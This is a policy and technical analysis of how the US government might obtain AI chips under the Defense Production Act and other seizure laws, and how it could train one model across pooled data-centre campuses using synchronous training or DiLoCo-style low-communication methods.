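The fullest argument for using the Act to get AI chips is *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024), published by a policy institute at Vanderbilt University. Dodge wants the government to build its own cloud for research and other public purposes. He argues that the Act's definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure, that a 2013 presidential directive lists information technology as critical infrastructure, and that AI chips, or GPUs, are essential to information technology. GPUs are therefore probably an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item", both of which the president may buy under Title III. The government could then use Title I to get ahead of other buyers, much as the Biden administration used it during the baby formula shortage of 2022. Dodge adds that the Reagan administration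 used the Act to support research on microelectronics and machine intelligence.

The proposal concerns new chips from manufacturers. Dodge does not argue that the government can take chips already in private clouds, so citing the paper for that claim overstates its argument.

Dodge's case for buying is mostly sound. The definitions seem to fit, but the further argument that a public cloud would serve the Act's aim of promoting renewable energy, because AI can help choose sites for wind farms, looks like an afterthought. Title III also requires the president to find that industry would not otherwise supply enough of the product and that the purchase is the most practical remedy, and any project above $50 million requires an act of Congress. But the president can waive these conditions in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

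Money is the tighter limit. The fund that pays for Title III may carry over at most 750 million dollars from year to year. At the 2025 rental price, that would rent about 230,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Colossus 2, for 100 days. Dodge thought the same sum would buy thousands of H100s. But the cap does not apply to new money from Congress, which gave the fund 588 million dollars for 2024. The Defense Department has asked for 30.4 billion for 2027, mostly for things like chemicals, minerals and munitions. That would be enough to rent the five leading developers' entire fleets for 100 days, at a cost of about 20 billion dollars.

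Government priority over new chips could matter more now than when Dodge wrote. If sales grew on trend, makers sold about 22 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, and a tenth of that would equal two sites the size of Colossus 2. The government would still need buildings, cooling and power for the chips, and the companies whose orders it had delayed own most of the suitable sites. Nvidia also relies on factories in Taiwan, which an American priority order does not bind. A treaty that stopped chip sales would rule out this option.

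### The threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those restrictions, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

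Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought the government's case depended on whether it was asking for an existing product or a new one. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale differed, though Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold. If the government wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, that looked much more like a new product. It would also raise a free-speech question, because a court might see training a model as expression. Rozenshtein compared this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected because Congress had never granted such a power. The government would have a stronger case under the Act, which does give it power to compel companies.

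The Pentagon did not carry out its threat. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to shut it out of military work. Anthropic sued over the label, so the judges had to consider the government's power to exclude the company rather than its power to conscript it.

The dispute was about a model and its terms of use, not chips, but Rozenshtein's distinction also applies to a training run. A government that brought its own code and engineers and wanted only chips would be asking cloud companies for a service they already offer. If it ordered OpenAI to build a model, OpenAI could object that it had never offered to build models to a government's design. The government would reply that the Act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology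 item. It is unclear which argument would win.

The episode is better evidence of how officials might use the Act informally. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, and reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. A company that expects to lose in court or wants future government contracts may hand over computing power without an order.

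### Oil, gas and refineries

In March 2026 the administration used the Act to issue an order to Sable Offshore, an oil company that had been trying to restart platforms and a pipeline on the coast near Santa Barbara. The Justice Department supplied a supporting legal opinion. Because the resistance came from authorities in California rather than from Sable, the order is weak evidence of what a president can do to an owner who objects. It is relevant to computing power because data centres need state permits for gas turbines, power lines and water. If courts accept that an order under the Act can override a state's objections, a president could help a willing AI company open a data centre campus sooner.

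The presidential determinations of April 2026 have even less to do with pooling. Trump invoked Title III for energy projects, including gas pipelines, storage and liquefied natural gas. The determinations mention data centres, but the aid goes to energy supply. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to 150 million dollars of Title III money for refineries. The administration evidently finds it easy to use the Act to fund supplies that industry depends on. More power for data centres would eventually mean more chips in operation, but none of this money gives the government a right to use those chips.

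### Seizure outside the Act

Two older laws still allow the government to seize plants. One applies when the country is at war or war is imminent, and lets the president place compulsory orders for military supplies and take over a factory whose owner refuses. The other is a section of the Selective Service Act, the law on military conscription. It does not require a war, but it covers only articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The Bush administration fell back on these two laws in 1991.

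Both laws were written for factories. To use them on a data centre, the government would have to argue that a trained model is a military supply and that the data centre manufactures it. A judge might accept this in a major war. Under the Selective Service Act, Congress would also have to authorise the purchase of such a model for the military, which would be hard to do in secret.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the government use or control "any facility or station for wire communication", with compensation for the owner, if the president proclaims a state or threat of war. The argument that this covers data centres because they send and receive data seems weak, since training a model is computing, not communication. The section fits the fibre between the sites much better, and a government could use it to take over long-distance lines for synchronisation. Woodrow Wilson's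 administration set a precedent when it ran the country's telephone and telegraph systems for a year from August 1918, under a resolution of Congress.

Without a statute, a president would have to claim that the office itself includes the power to seize. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, and ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co.* v. *Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the order. Two statutes, including Title II of the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

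Courts today rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, weakest when Congress had opposed it, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. A president who seized data centres in peacetime would be in a worse position than Truman, who could point to an existing seizure law that Congress has since let expire and never replaced.

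The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after his order, and a lower court had done so within about three weeks. If courts ruled as quickly against a 100-day training run, the government would lose the chips by about the halfway mark, though it could keep the partly trained model if it had saved a copy elsewhere. Congress could prevent this by passing a new requisition law, which it might do within days of an attack or a treaty collapse.

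### Compensation

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even temporarily. In 1943 the government seized a coal mine belonging to the Pewee Coal Company to prevent a strike, left the company's managers in place and ran the mine for less than six months. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that this was a taking and that the government owed the company for losses it had caused.

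Compensation is usually the market rent, but the government can owe more. During the Second World War the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years. The laundry had no other plant, so it couldn't serve its regular customers, many of whom would not come back. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that Kimball could claim for the lost value of its customer relationships as well as for the use of its building and machines. For a company like Google or Microsoft, a similar claim could far exceed the rent on its chips.

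Customers that rent chips might get no compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, including a large quantity that the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy at a good price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and only frustrated Omnia's contract. Most developers that rent chips would be in Omnia's position. A developer that leased an entire building might do better, because a lease is property. In 1945 the Court awarded compensation to General Motors after the Army took over part of a warehouse that the company leased.

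None of this prevents a seizure, since owners normally get money afterwards rather than their chips back. But it removes most of the government's financial reason to seize chips instead of contracting for them.

### The railways, and the people who run the machines

The closest American precedent for pooling competing companies' equipment is the federal takeover of the railways in the First World War. The companies first tried to do this themselves, with a board of railway executives coordinating traffic from April 1917, but by the winter loaded freight cars were blocking the lines to the eastern ports. On 28 December the government took control of most of the network, under a 1916 law that let the president take over transport systems in wartime. William McAdoo, the treasury secretary, ran it as a single system, pooling freight cars, sharing terminals between rival companies and sending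 goods by the most direct route, whoever owned the track. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920, having lost over a billion dollars.

Wilson had advantages that a president pooling AI chips would lack. Congress had passed a law for this purpose, and in March 1918 it guaranteed each railway, as compensation, its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The railways were also easier to pool, because nearly all American lines had used the same gauge since 1886 and already ran each other's cars. Nvidia chips and TPUs are less compatible, so a training run can't move between them as easily.

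McAdoo also kept the railway workers in their jobs, and the government raised their pay. In 1952, Truman's commerce secretary likewise asked the presidents of the steel companies to manage their own mills for the government. An AI campus needs technicians to replace failed chips and engineers to keep the network and software running. A frontier run also needs researchers who can tell when training is going wrong, and the government has few people of its own in any of these roles.

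The law gives a president far less power over the people who run AI chips than over the chips themselves. Title I excludes "contracts of employment" from priority orders, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. A president can order a company to perform a service, and the company can tell its employees to do the work, but they can resign. In November 2023, within days of the board dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. A few dozen resignations among the people who understand a training system could delay a state run longer than a lawsuit would. A priority order that leaves the owner in charge carries less risk of resignations than a seizure, because staff keep the same employer and pay.

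The government can use the Act's section on voluntary agreements to get rival companies to cooperate. Companies that join such an agreement get a defence against antitrust suits, so engineers from Google and OpenAI could share code and plans that would otherwise be risky to exchange under competition law. A president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Title VII also allows the government to keep a reserve of industry executives who volunteer for public service in an emergency. Both schemes depend on consent, which companies are more likely to give if they see a foreign threat than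 if the government has just taken them to court.

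## Training across sites joined by dedicated fibre

Once a government had the use of several campuses, it would have to connect them. Ordinary synchronised training, in which the sites exchange gradients at every step, can run across campuses hundreds of kilometres apart if the network between them is fast enough. Epoch AI has done the calculations for a very large run of this kind. Several companies have trained across sites, though with far fewer chips or over much shorter distances.

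### A run on 23 sites

Few places in the United States could supply a single data centre with several gigawatts of electricity, so Epoch AI imagined a smaller one near each of 23 gas power plants in the east of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join the data centres.

With 10 gigawatts between them, the sites could run 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 9 million H100s. That is eight times the capacity of Colossus 2 and perhaps 30 per cent of the American fleet in autumn 2026. Using 8-bit numbers at 30 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times as much as Grok 4 needed.

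The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 4 trillion, to process each token. The largest model with published training details, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, has 2 trillion parameters in total.

At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add 5 per cent to each step, a little under 250 milliseconds, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer. This estimate is cautious because some of the synchronisation could overlap with computing.

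### Ring all-reduce

Every site needs the sum of all 23 gradients to keep its copy of the model identical to the others. If the sites sent their gradients to one central site, the lines into it would have to carry 22 of them at once. A method called ring all-reduce spreads the load evenly.

Each site cuts its gradient into 23 pieces. For the first piece, one site sends its numbers to its neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sum along the ring. Sites on the other side of the ring do the same in the opposite direction. The two partial sums meet halfway, at a site that now has the total and sends it back both ways until every site has a copy. The other 22 pieces travel at the same time, each with a different meeting point, so all the lines stay in use.

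Each line ends up carrying about one full gradient in each direction, however many sites there are. The time this takes is:

synchronisation time = gradient size / bandwidth + ring length × 5 microseconds per km

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient of the 72-trillion-parameter model is 1,152 terabits. Lines of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second carry it in 0.19 seconds. Travel time around the ring adds 0.024 seconds and the switches add less than a thousandth of a second, for a total of about 0.22 seconds.

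### Bandwidth and distance

Nearly nine tenths of the synchronisation time depends on bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth would add 0.19 seconds to each synchronisation, while doubling the length of the ring would add only 0.024 seconds. The ring could be about 12,000 km long before synchronisation exceeded the 0.25-second limit.

A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. It assumed an 11,000 km loop and a simpler exchange that goes round the loop twice, which takes 0.11 seconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could still complete 240 million steps. By contrast, a single switch of 51.2 terabits per second would need about 5 seconds to exchange the gradient of a 16-trillion-parameter model, even at 8 bits per parameter.

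Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, expect latency to be the limit in the long term. Permits and digging account for most of the cost of a fibre route, so a cable with 1,000 pairs of fibres costs only slightly more than one with 200, but the latency is the same. This is compatible with Epoch AI's arithmetic. A company with years to build can buy all the bandwidth it needs, leaving latency as the only limit, but a government in a hurry has to use existing fibre and would run short of bandwidth first.

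Epoch AI's result depends heavily on the billion-token batch. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, a step on the same chips would take 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second synchronisation would lengthen the run by about 80 per cent unless the sites could overlap some of it with computing. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, puts the critical batch size of recent large models roughly in the tens of millions of tokens. Larger batches may still work for a run that uses as much text as Epoch AI's.

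Distance also slows training indirectly, because long lines lose more data. Networks send data in small packets and have to resend any that go missing. Epoch AI expects about one resend per synchronisation, adding a millisecond. In Meta's network, Li and colleagues observed that lines between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as lines within a building. They then simulated a run on 100,000 chips with data parallelism between buildings, and raised the delay on the lines from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre. Each step took 7 per cent longer on a network that lost no packets and 30 per cent longer on one that lost 0.02 per cent of them.

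The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about software. Li and colleagues simulated a common protocol that resends everything after a missing packet, while Epoch AI assumed one that resends only the missing packet. Engineers can choose the better protocol or send spare data in advance, but every site has to support whichever method they choose.

### The same sum for a trillion parameters

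A smaller run needs far less bandwidth. For comparison, Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports that Microsoft built a trillion-parameter model on MAI-Base-1 and pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains on that many tokens in 100 days and uses the same share of its parameters on each token as Epoch AI's model. Scaling the batch with the square root of the data, as Epoch AI did, gives a batch of 135 million tokens.

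| Run of 100 days | H100-equivalents needed | Time per step | Gradient | Bandwidth for a 5% delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 trillion parameters, batch of 1.1 billion | 9 million | 4.8 s | 1,152 terabits | about 6,000 terabits/s |
| 1 trillion parameters, batch of 135 million | 2,000 | 39 s | 16 terabits | 8 terabits/s |
| 1 trillion parameters, batch of 63 million | 2,000 | 18 s | 16 terabits | 18 terabits/s |

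A single pair of fibres can carry about 51 terabits per second with the equipment Epoch AI assumes, so one pair between neighbouring sites would be enough for the trillion-parameter run. But no one would pool campuses for that run, because it needs only 2,000 H100-equivalents, and Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 chips in a single network.

The need shrinks mainly because the run uses fewer chips. If a government used all 9 million H100-equivalents to train the trillion-parameter model with the batch of 135 million, each step would take 8 milliseconds. Light takes three times as long to travel round the ring, so the distance would keep the chips waiting most of the time, whatever the bandwidth. To use millions of chips at distant sites, a state would have to either train a much larger model than any developer has described, in much larger batches, or synchronise less often and accept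 some loss of quality.

### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates that its network would cost about 410 million dollars. Digging and laying a cable costs about 53,000 dollars per kilometre, and 120 pairs of fibre add 6,700 per kilometre, so the ring would cost roughly 290 million. Each site also needs about 240 switches at around 20,000 dollars each, which adds 120 million across all the sites. Building the data centres would cost about 90 billion dollars, so the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of construction. Filling them with Nvidia's racks would cost at least another 150 billion.

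The budget leaves out some expensive parts. Each line would carry 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends to turn electrical signals into light and back. The whole ring would need 345,000 transceivers, so every 1,000 dollars in the price of a transceiver adds 345 million dollars to the cost. Patel and colleagues explain that long routes also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km. Epoch AI allows 2.4 to 4.8 million dollars for these, which is a few hundred dollars per amplifier across 120 pairs of fibre and looks far too low.

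Even at ten times Epoch AI's price, the network would still cost less than 5 per cent as much as the buildings.

### Runs across nearby buildings

Google trained the first Gemini models at several sites, according to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, whom Lockwood quotes in *Multicluster training*. Lockwood's summary of Google's technical paper explains that Google grouped its TPUs into pods of 4,096, gave each pod a copy of the model and synchronised the pods within and between data centres. This is ordinary data parallelism, which Google had working across sites as early as 2023.

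The sites may have been close together, though Epoch AI calls their geographic spread unclear. Patel and colleagues describe three Google campuses around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth 50 miles away in Lincoln. Google has a similar group around Columbus, Ohio, and its software can split a run across the campuses of one region. For the later Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four neighbouring buildings, possibly on a single campus.

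Li and colleagues report that Meta has run training jobs on 100,000 chips in several buildings since Llama 4, using data parallelism between buildings and methods that need more communication within them. Only 11 per cent of the traffic went between buildings. Of the messages between buildings, 99 per cent arrived within 85 microseconds, so given the speed of light in fibre, the buildings were less than about 17 km apart. For longer distances, the researchers had to use simulations and a test network with up to 500 km of fibre on spools.

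Meta's newer Prometheus cluster shows that links of the size in Epoch AI's design are feasible. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions, three to eight times what the design needs. But according to Techstrong IT, the system connects adjacent data centres and has strict limits on distance and latency.

OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a discussion that the company also used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one was big enough. He did not say how far apart the clusters were. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes part of the discussion.

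### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

The clearest public result over a long distance comes from Nvidia. Its engineers trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one data centre in Chicago. They then moved half of the work to Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, so that each site had 1,536 chips. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Training ran at more than 96 per cent of its original speed, and chip utilisation fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

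The engineers used a two-level version of all-reduce. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, then the two sites exchanged the sums, and each site distributed the result to its own chips. This sent much less data over the fibre between the sites. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing, so most of the delay did not slow training.

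This confirms that distance alone does little harm to data parallelism. It is weaker evidence about a state pool, because 1,536 chips per site is tiny compared with the number on a modern campus, and the bandwidth a run needs grows with the number of chips. Both data centres also belonged to Oracle's cloud. Nvidia published the latency of the line but not its bandwidth. It also sells the chips and network equipment that such runs require, so it had an interest in a good result.

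### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has made the boldest claims about training over long distances. In November 2025 it announced that a dedicated network, the AI WAN, connected its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to a sister site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the sites will work together on single training jobs and finish in weeks what used to take months.

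Neither that article nor Microsoft's more technical *Infinite scale* names a model trained across the two sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said developers would need to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft did not finish its first data centre at the Wisconsin site until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

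Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes a more modest arrangement, in which pre-training typically stays at one site and another site handles reinforcement learning or generates training data. This is plausible, since those two jobs tolerate slow connections better than pre-training does, but the magazine wrote the article partly with an AI tool and cites no source inside Microsoft for the claim.

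Lockwood quotes Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, putting the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second in 2025, which is high for one that spans states. A single line with all of that capacity could carry a trillion-parameter gradient in 0.04 seconds and the 72-trillion-parameter gradient in about 3 seconds. The second time is too long for Epoch AI's 5 per cent limit but short enough for a slower run.

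### The frontier models of 2026

No public evidence shows that anyone trained a frontier model of 2026 across distant sites. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, which its president, Greg Brockman, called the company's first run of that size. A hundred thousand Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the capacity at Abilene alone. OpenAI lists both Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater among the supercomputers it uses to train frontier models, but doesn't claim that it joins them for one run. *OpenAI’s 10GW Compute Push Is the Kind of Infrastructure Story That Makes*, on the minor website CalcSnippets, reports a statement by OpenAI that it trained the earlier GPT-5.5 at Abilene.

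Companies have had little reason to train frontier models across more distant sites. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta alone could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. That would be about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times the training compute of Grok 4. The lack of long-distance frontier runs is therefore weak evidence that they are impractical. Still, a government attempting one would be among the first, and would probably meet problems that have no published solution.

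### One owner, one plan

A single company controlled the sites and the network between them in all of these cases except perhaps GPT-4.5, about which little is public. Google designs its own chips, data centres and training software. Microsoft gave its two Fairwater sites the same architecture. According to a Meta engineering post, in a copy on EngGist, Meta searches for new sites outwards from an existing campus because distance hurts performance. Its fibre team checks how soon each candidate could get a connection, and the company can reject a site that would be hard to link.

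A government would have to use the campuses where they are. A ring through the five largest American sites of November 2026 would be over 4,000 km long even in straight lines, about as long as Epoch AI's ring. That distance is manageable. But the owners chose the sites for land and power, and sized the fibre links out of each campus for their own plans. The sites also use three makes of chip with different internal networks.

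The links between campuses could use a common standard. Patel and colleagues note that even Microsoft, which relies heavily on Nvidia's InfiniBand inside its data centres, uses ordinary Ethernet between them. Connecting a TPU site to an Nvidia site is therefore mostly a software problem, but the engineers who understand each system work for competing companies.

### Using fibre that already exists

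According to Patel and colleagues, most American cities have plenty of unused fibre, because companies that dig a trench usually lay hundreds or thousands of pairs in case they need them later. Cables also run beside most major roads, railways and power lines. Microsoft built part of its AI network from fibre it had bought years earlier for other purposes.

Epoch AI's full design would take 120 fibre pairs on every route, most of the 144 in a standard cable, but a government could manage with far fewer. It could lease ten pairs between each of the five largest sites, enough for about 500 terabits per second, and train Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model on their 4.4 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. If the batch were scaled down to match the smaller amount of training text, each step would take about 7 seconds and each synchronisation a little under 2. Synchronisation would lengthen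 the run by about a quarter, or less if the sites sent data while computing. That delay is tolerable if it avoids digging new trenches, though the plan again relies on batches of hundreds of millions of tokens.

de Looper (2026), in *Microsoft and AWS launch a managed multicloud interconnect*, reports that in September 2026 the rivals Microsoft and Amazon began offering customers private connections that make it easier to move data between their clouds, with AI workloads in mind. A joint training run would be a different kind of project, because it would need hundreds of terabits per second between the training clusters themselves. But the two companies have at least settled how to connect and manage a shared line.

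### How long new links take to build

Epoch AI gives no construction schedule for its network, and Patel and colleagues say only that regulations and working timescales keep companies from laying fibre instantly. As a rough guide, Microsoft added over 120,000 miles of fibre to its network in a year, some of it repurposed. The industry usually counts each strand separately, and by that measure Epoch AI's ring needs about 720,000 miles, six times as much. This comparison overstates the construction time, because a crew that has dug a trench can lay 240 strands almost as quickly as 20. Digging the ring's 4,800 km of trench and getting the permits would take most of the time.

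Microsoft completed its Wisconsin campus just over two years after announcing it, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). A company can build its fibre network during that time, so the network need not delay the first run. A government that pools finished campuses can only start connecting them after they are built. If spare fibre passes close to every site, the government might need some months to lease the pairs, dig the last few kilometres and install transceivers and amplifiers. New long-distance routes would more likely take a year or longer. Both durations are guesses, but in a breakout the difference between them would matter more than the cost of the network.

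Connecting sites can be disruptive even over short distances. Converge Digest reports that Meta assembled a cluster of 129,000 H100s by emptying five neighbouring data centres, digging new trenches for fibre and quadrupling the network's capacity. Meta owned all five buildings and could move its own customers' work elsewhere.

### Failures and permits

Epoch AI concedes that a run across many sites would be less reliable than one on a single campus, since every long-distance link adds a possible point of failure. Saving copies of the model, scheduling the work and keeping the sites in step also become more complicated. In ordinary synchronised training, every chip waits for the slowest. Patel and colleagues cite a ByteDance run in which utilisation fell from 40 to 30 per cent as a few chips slowed down, until engineers found them and restarted. They add that a single failed chip can force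 100,000 others to go back to the last saved copy.

If each of 23 sites were down 1 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments, all 23 would be running together only 79 per cent of the time. With data parallelism, the remaining sites can carry on without the missing one, but the software has to handle this automatically. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI's system could keep up with, and wanted better fault tolerance before a run ten times larger. OpenAI had one team in charge of that system, whereas engineers in a pool of rival companies would first have to work out whose equipment had failed.

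Epoch AI also expects trouble with permits, because a fibre route across several states must meet different rules in each. It thinks companies would rather build one large campus where they can, and link many smaller ones only when they want more power than a single site can provide. The federal government could speed up the permits for its own project. It might also avoid most permits by leasing existing lines, or by taking them over in wartime under the Communications Act.

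## Decoupled DiLoCo: training across sites with little communication

Campuses that exchange gradients at every step need hundreds of terabits per second of bandwidth between them, and a government might spend months leasing and equipping the fibre. Google researchers have developed methods that cut the bandwidth needed several hundredfold by letting each site train alone for many steps between synchronisations. The first was DiLoCo (2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication. The latest, Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026), also keeps a run going when a site fails or leaves.

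On the evidence so far, a handful of large campuses could train one model this way over existing lines. With up to eight sites, reaching the same quality would probably take less than 50 per cent more computing. But this is an extrapolation, because Google's published tests used models far smaller than frontier ones.

### Inner steps and outer steps

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a training procedure in which the sites' copies of the model diverge for a while, and then the sites synchronize them.

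All sites start from the same parameters, θ. Each trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps, and they use AdamW, the usual rule for turning a language model's gradients into parameter changes. Site number m ends up with its own parameters, θm, and calculates how far it has moved:

Δm = θ − θm

This difference is the outer gradient. It plays the part of an ordinary gradient but covers H steps instead of one. The M sites average their outer gradients:

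Δ = (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + ΔM) / M

Every site then applies the same outer step to the shared starting point. The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of past outer gradients:

new v = μ × v + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × new v)

Here η sets the size of the step, and μ sets how slowly the influence of earlier rounds fades (Google's later experiments use 0.9). Momentum moves a parameter further when successive rounds push it the same way, and partly cancels the pushes when they go in opposite directions. With μ at zero and η at one, the outer step would average the sites' parameters, but Douillard and colleagues found that an outer step without momentum performed poorly.

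In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million parameters and synchronised every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of computation and 500 times the communication. That baseline used the extra chips to make each batch eight times larger. A stronger baseline, which took eight times as many steps instead, reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

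Longer intervals make the model somewhat worse, with perplexity rising by 2.9 per cent when H was raised from 50 to 1,000. Copies that train alone for longer end up further apart, so averaging them gives a poorer approximation of joint training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), another Google study, suggests that the harm shrinks as models grow.

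### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method reduces the total data sent but not the peak. At the end of each round, every site has to send an update for the whole model at once while its chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to fix this.

The researchers first split the model into fragments of a few layers each and staggered the exchanges. With two fragments and 100 training steps between exchanges of each (H = 100), for example, the sites synchronise the first fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The link between sites therefore never has to carry the whole model at once.

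The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the result arrives a few steps later, the software blends it with the local parameters. Delays of up to ten steps raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by less than 0.2 per cent.

Finally, they compressed each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the scale, with no visible effect on quality. Each site still adds the numbers at 32-bit precision. Four bits is probably close to the limit, since 2-bit numbers raised the loss by 32 per cent in later Google tests.

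With all three changes, two copies of a billion-parameter model exchanged 1.1 terabytes while training on 25 billion tokens, compared with 441 terabytes under ordinary data parallelism. The final models were about equally good. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, ordinary training would have taken 109 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 53 minutes. With unlimited bandwidth, Streaming DiLoCo would have taken 40 minutes.

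Researchers outside Google are also working on training with less communication. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a university-developed method that sends only the fast-changing part of the gradient, and it reports about the same loss as with full synchronisation.

### Bandwidth for a trillion parameters

Suppose several sites train a trillion-parameter model and take a step every ten seconds. A 16-bit gradient is 16 terabits, so exchanging one at every step takes 1.6 terabits per second. If the sites instead exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds to send 4 terabits, which takes 4 gigabits per second. The longer interval cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, and the compression cuts it by another factor of 4.

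| What the sites exchange | Size | Time available | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradient, every step | 16 terabits | 10 s | 1,600 gigabits/s |
| 16-bit update, every 24 steps | 16 terabits | 240 s | 67 gigabits/s |
| 4-bit update, every 24 steps | 4 terabits | 240 s | 17 gigabits/s |
| 4-bit update, every 100 steps | 4 terabits | 1,000 s | 4 gigabits/s |

The lower figures depend on streaming. Under the original DiLoCo, a 4-gigabit-per-second line would take 1,000 seconds to send the update after every 1,000 seconds of training, leaving the chips idle half the time. The last row also has less evidence than the others. Google tested 4 bits and 100 steps together with two copies of a small model, while its tests of Decoupled DiLoCo with eight or more copies used an interval of 24 steps.

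Larger runs still need more bandwidth. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model on the five largest American campuses would take a step about every 7 seconds, and ordinary synchronisation would slow it noticeably even with ten pairs of fibres between sites. With 4-bit updates every 24 steps, the sites would have 168 seconds to exchange 288 terabits. That requires 1.7 terabits per second, about 3 per cent of what one pair of fibres can carry.

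### Learners that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still runs in lockstep, so one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Pluralis Research, describes the same problem with DiLoCo, where a single failed link can abort the exchange and skipping it risks instability. The paper proposes that sites average their copies of the model with random partners instead, so that a missed exchange only leaves the copies a little further apart.

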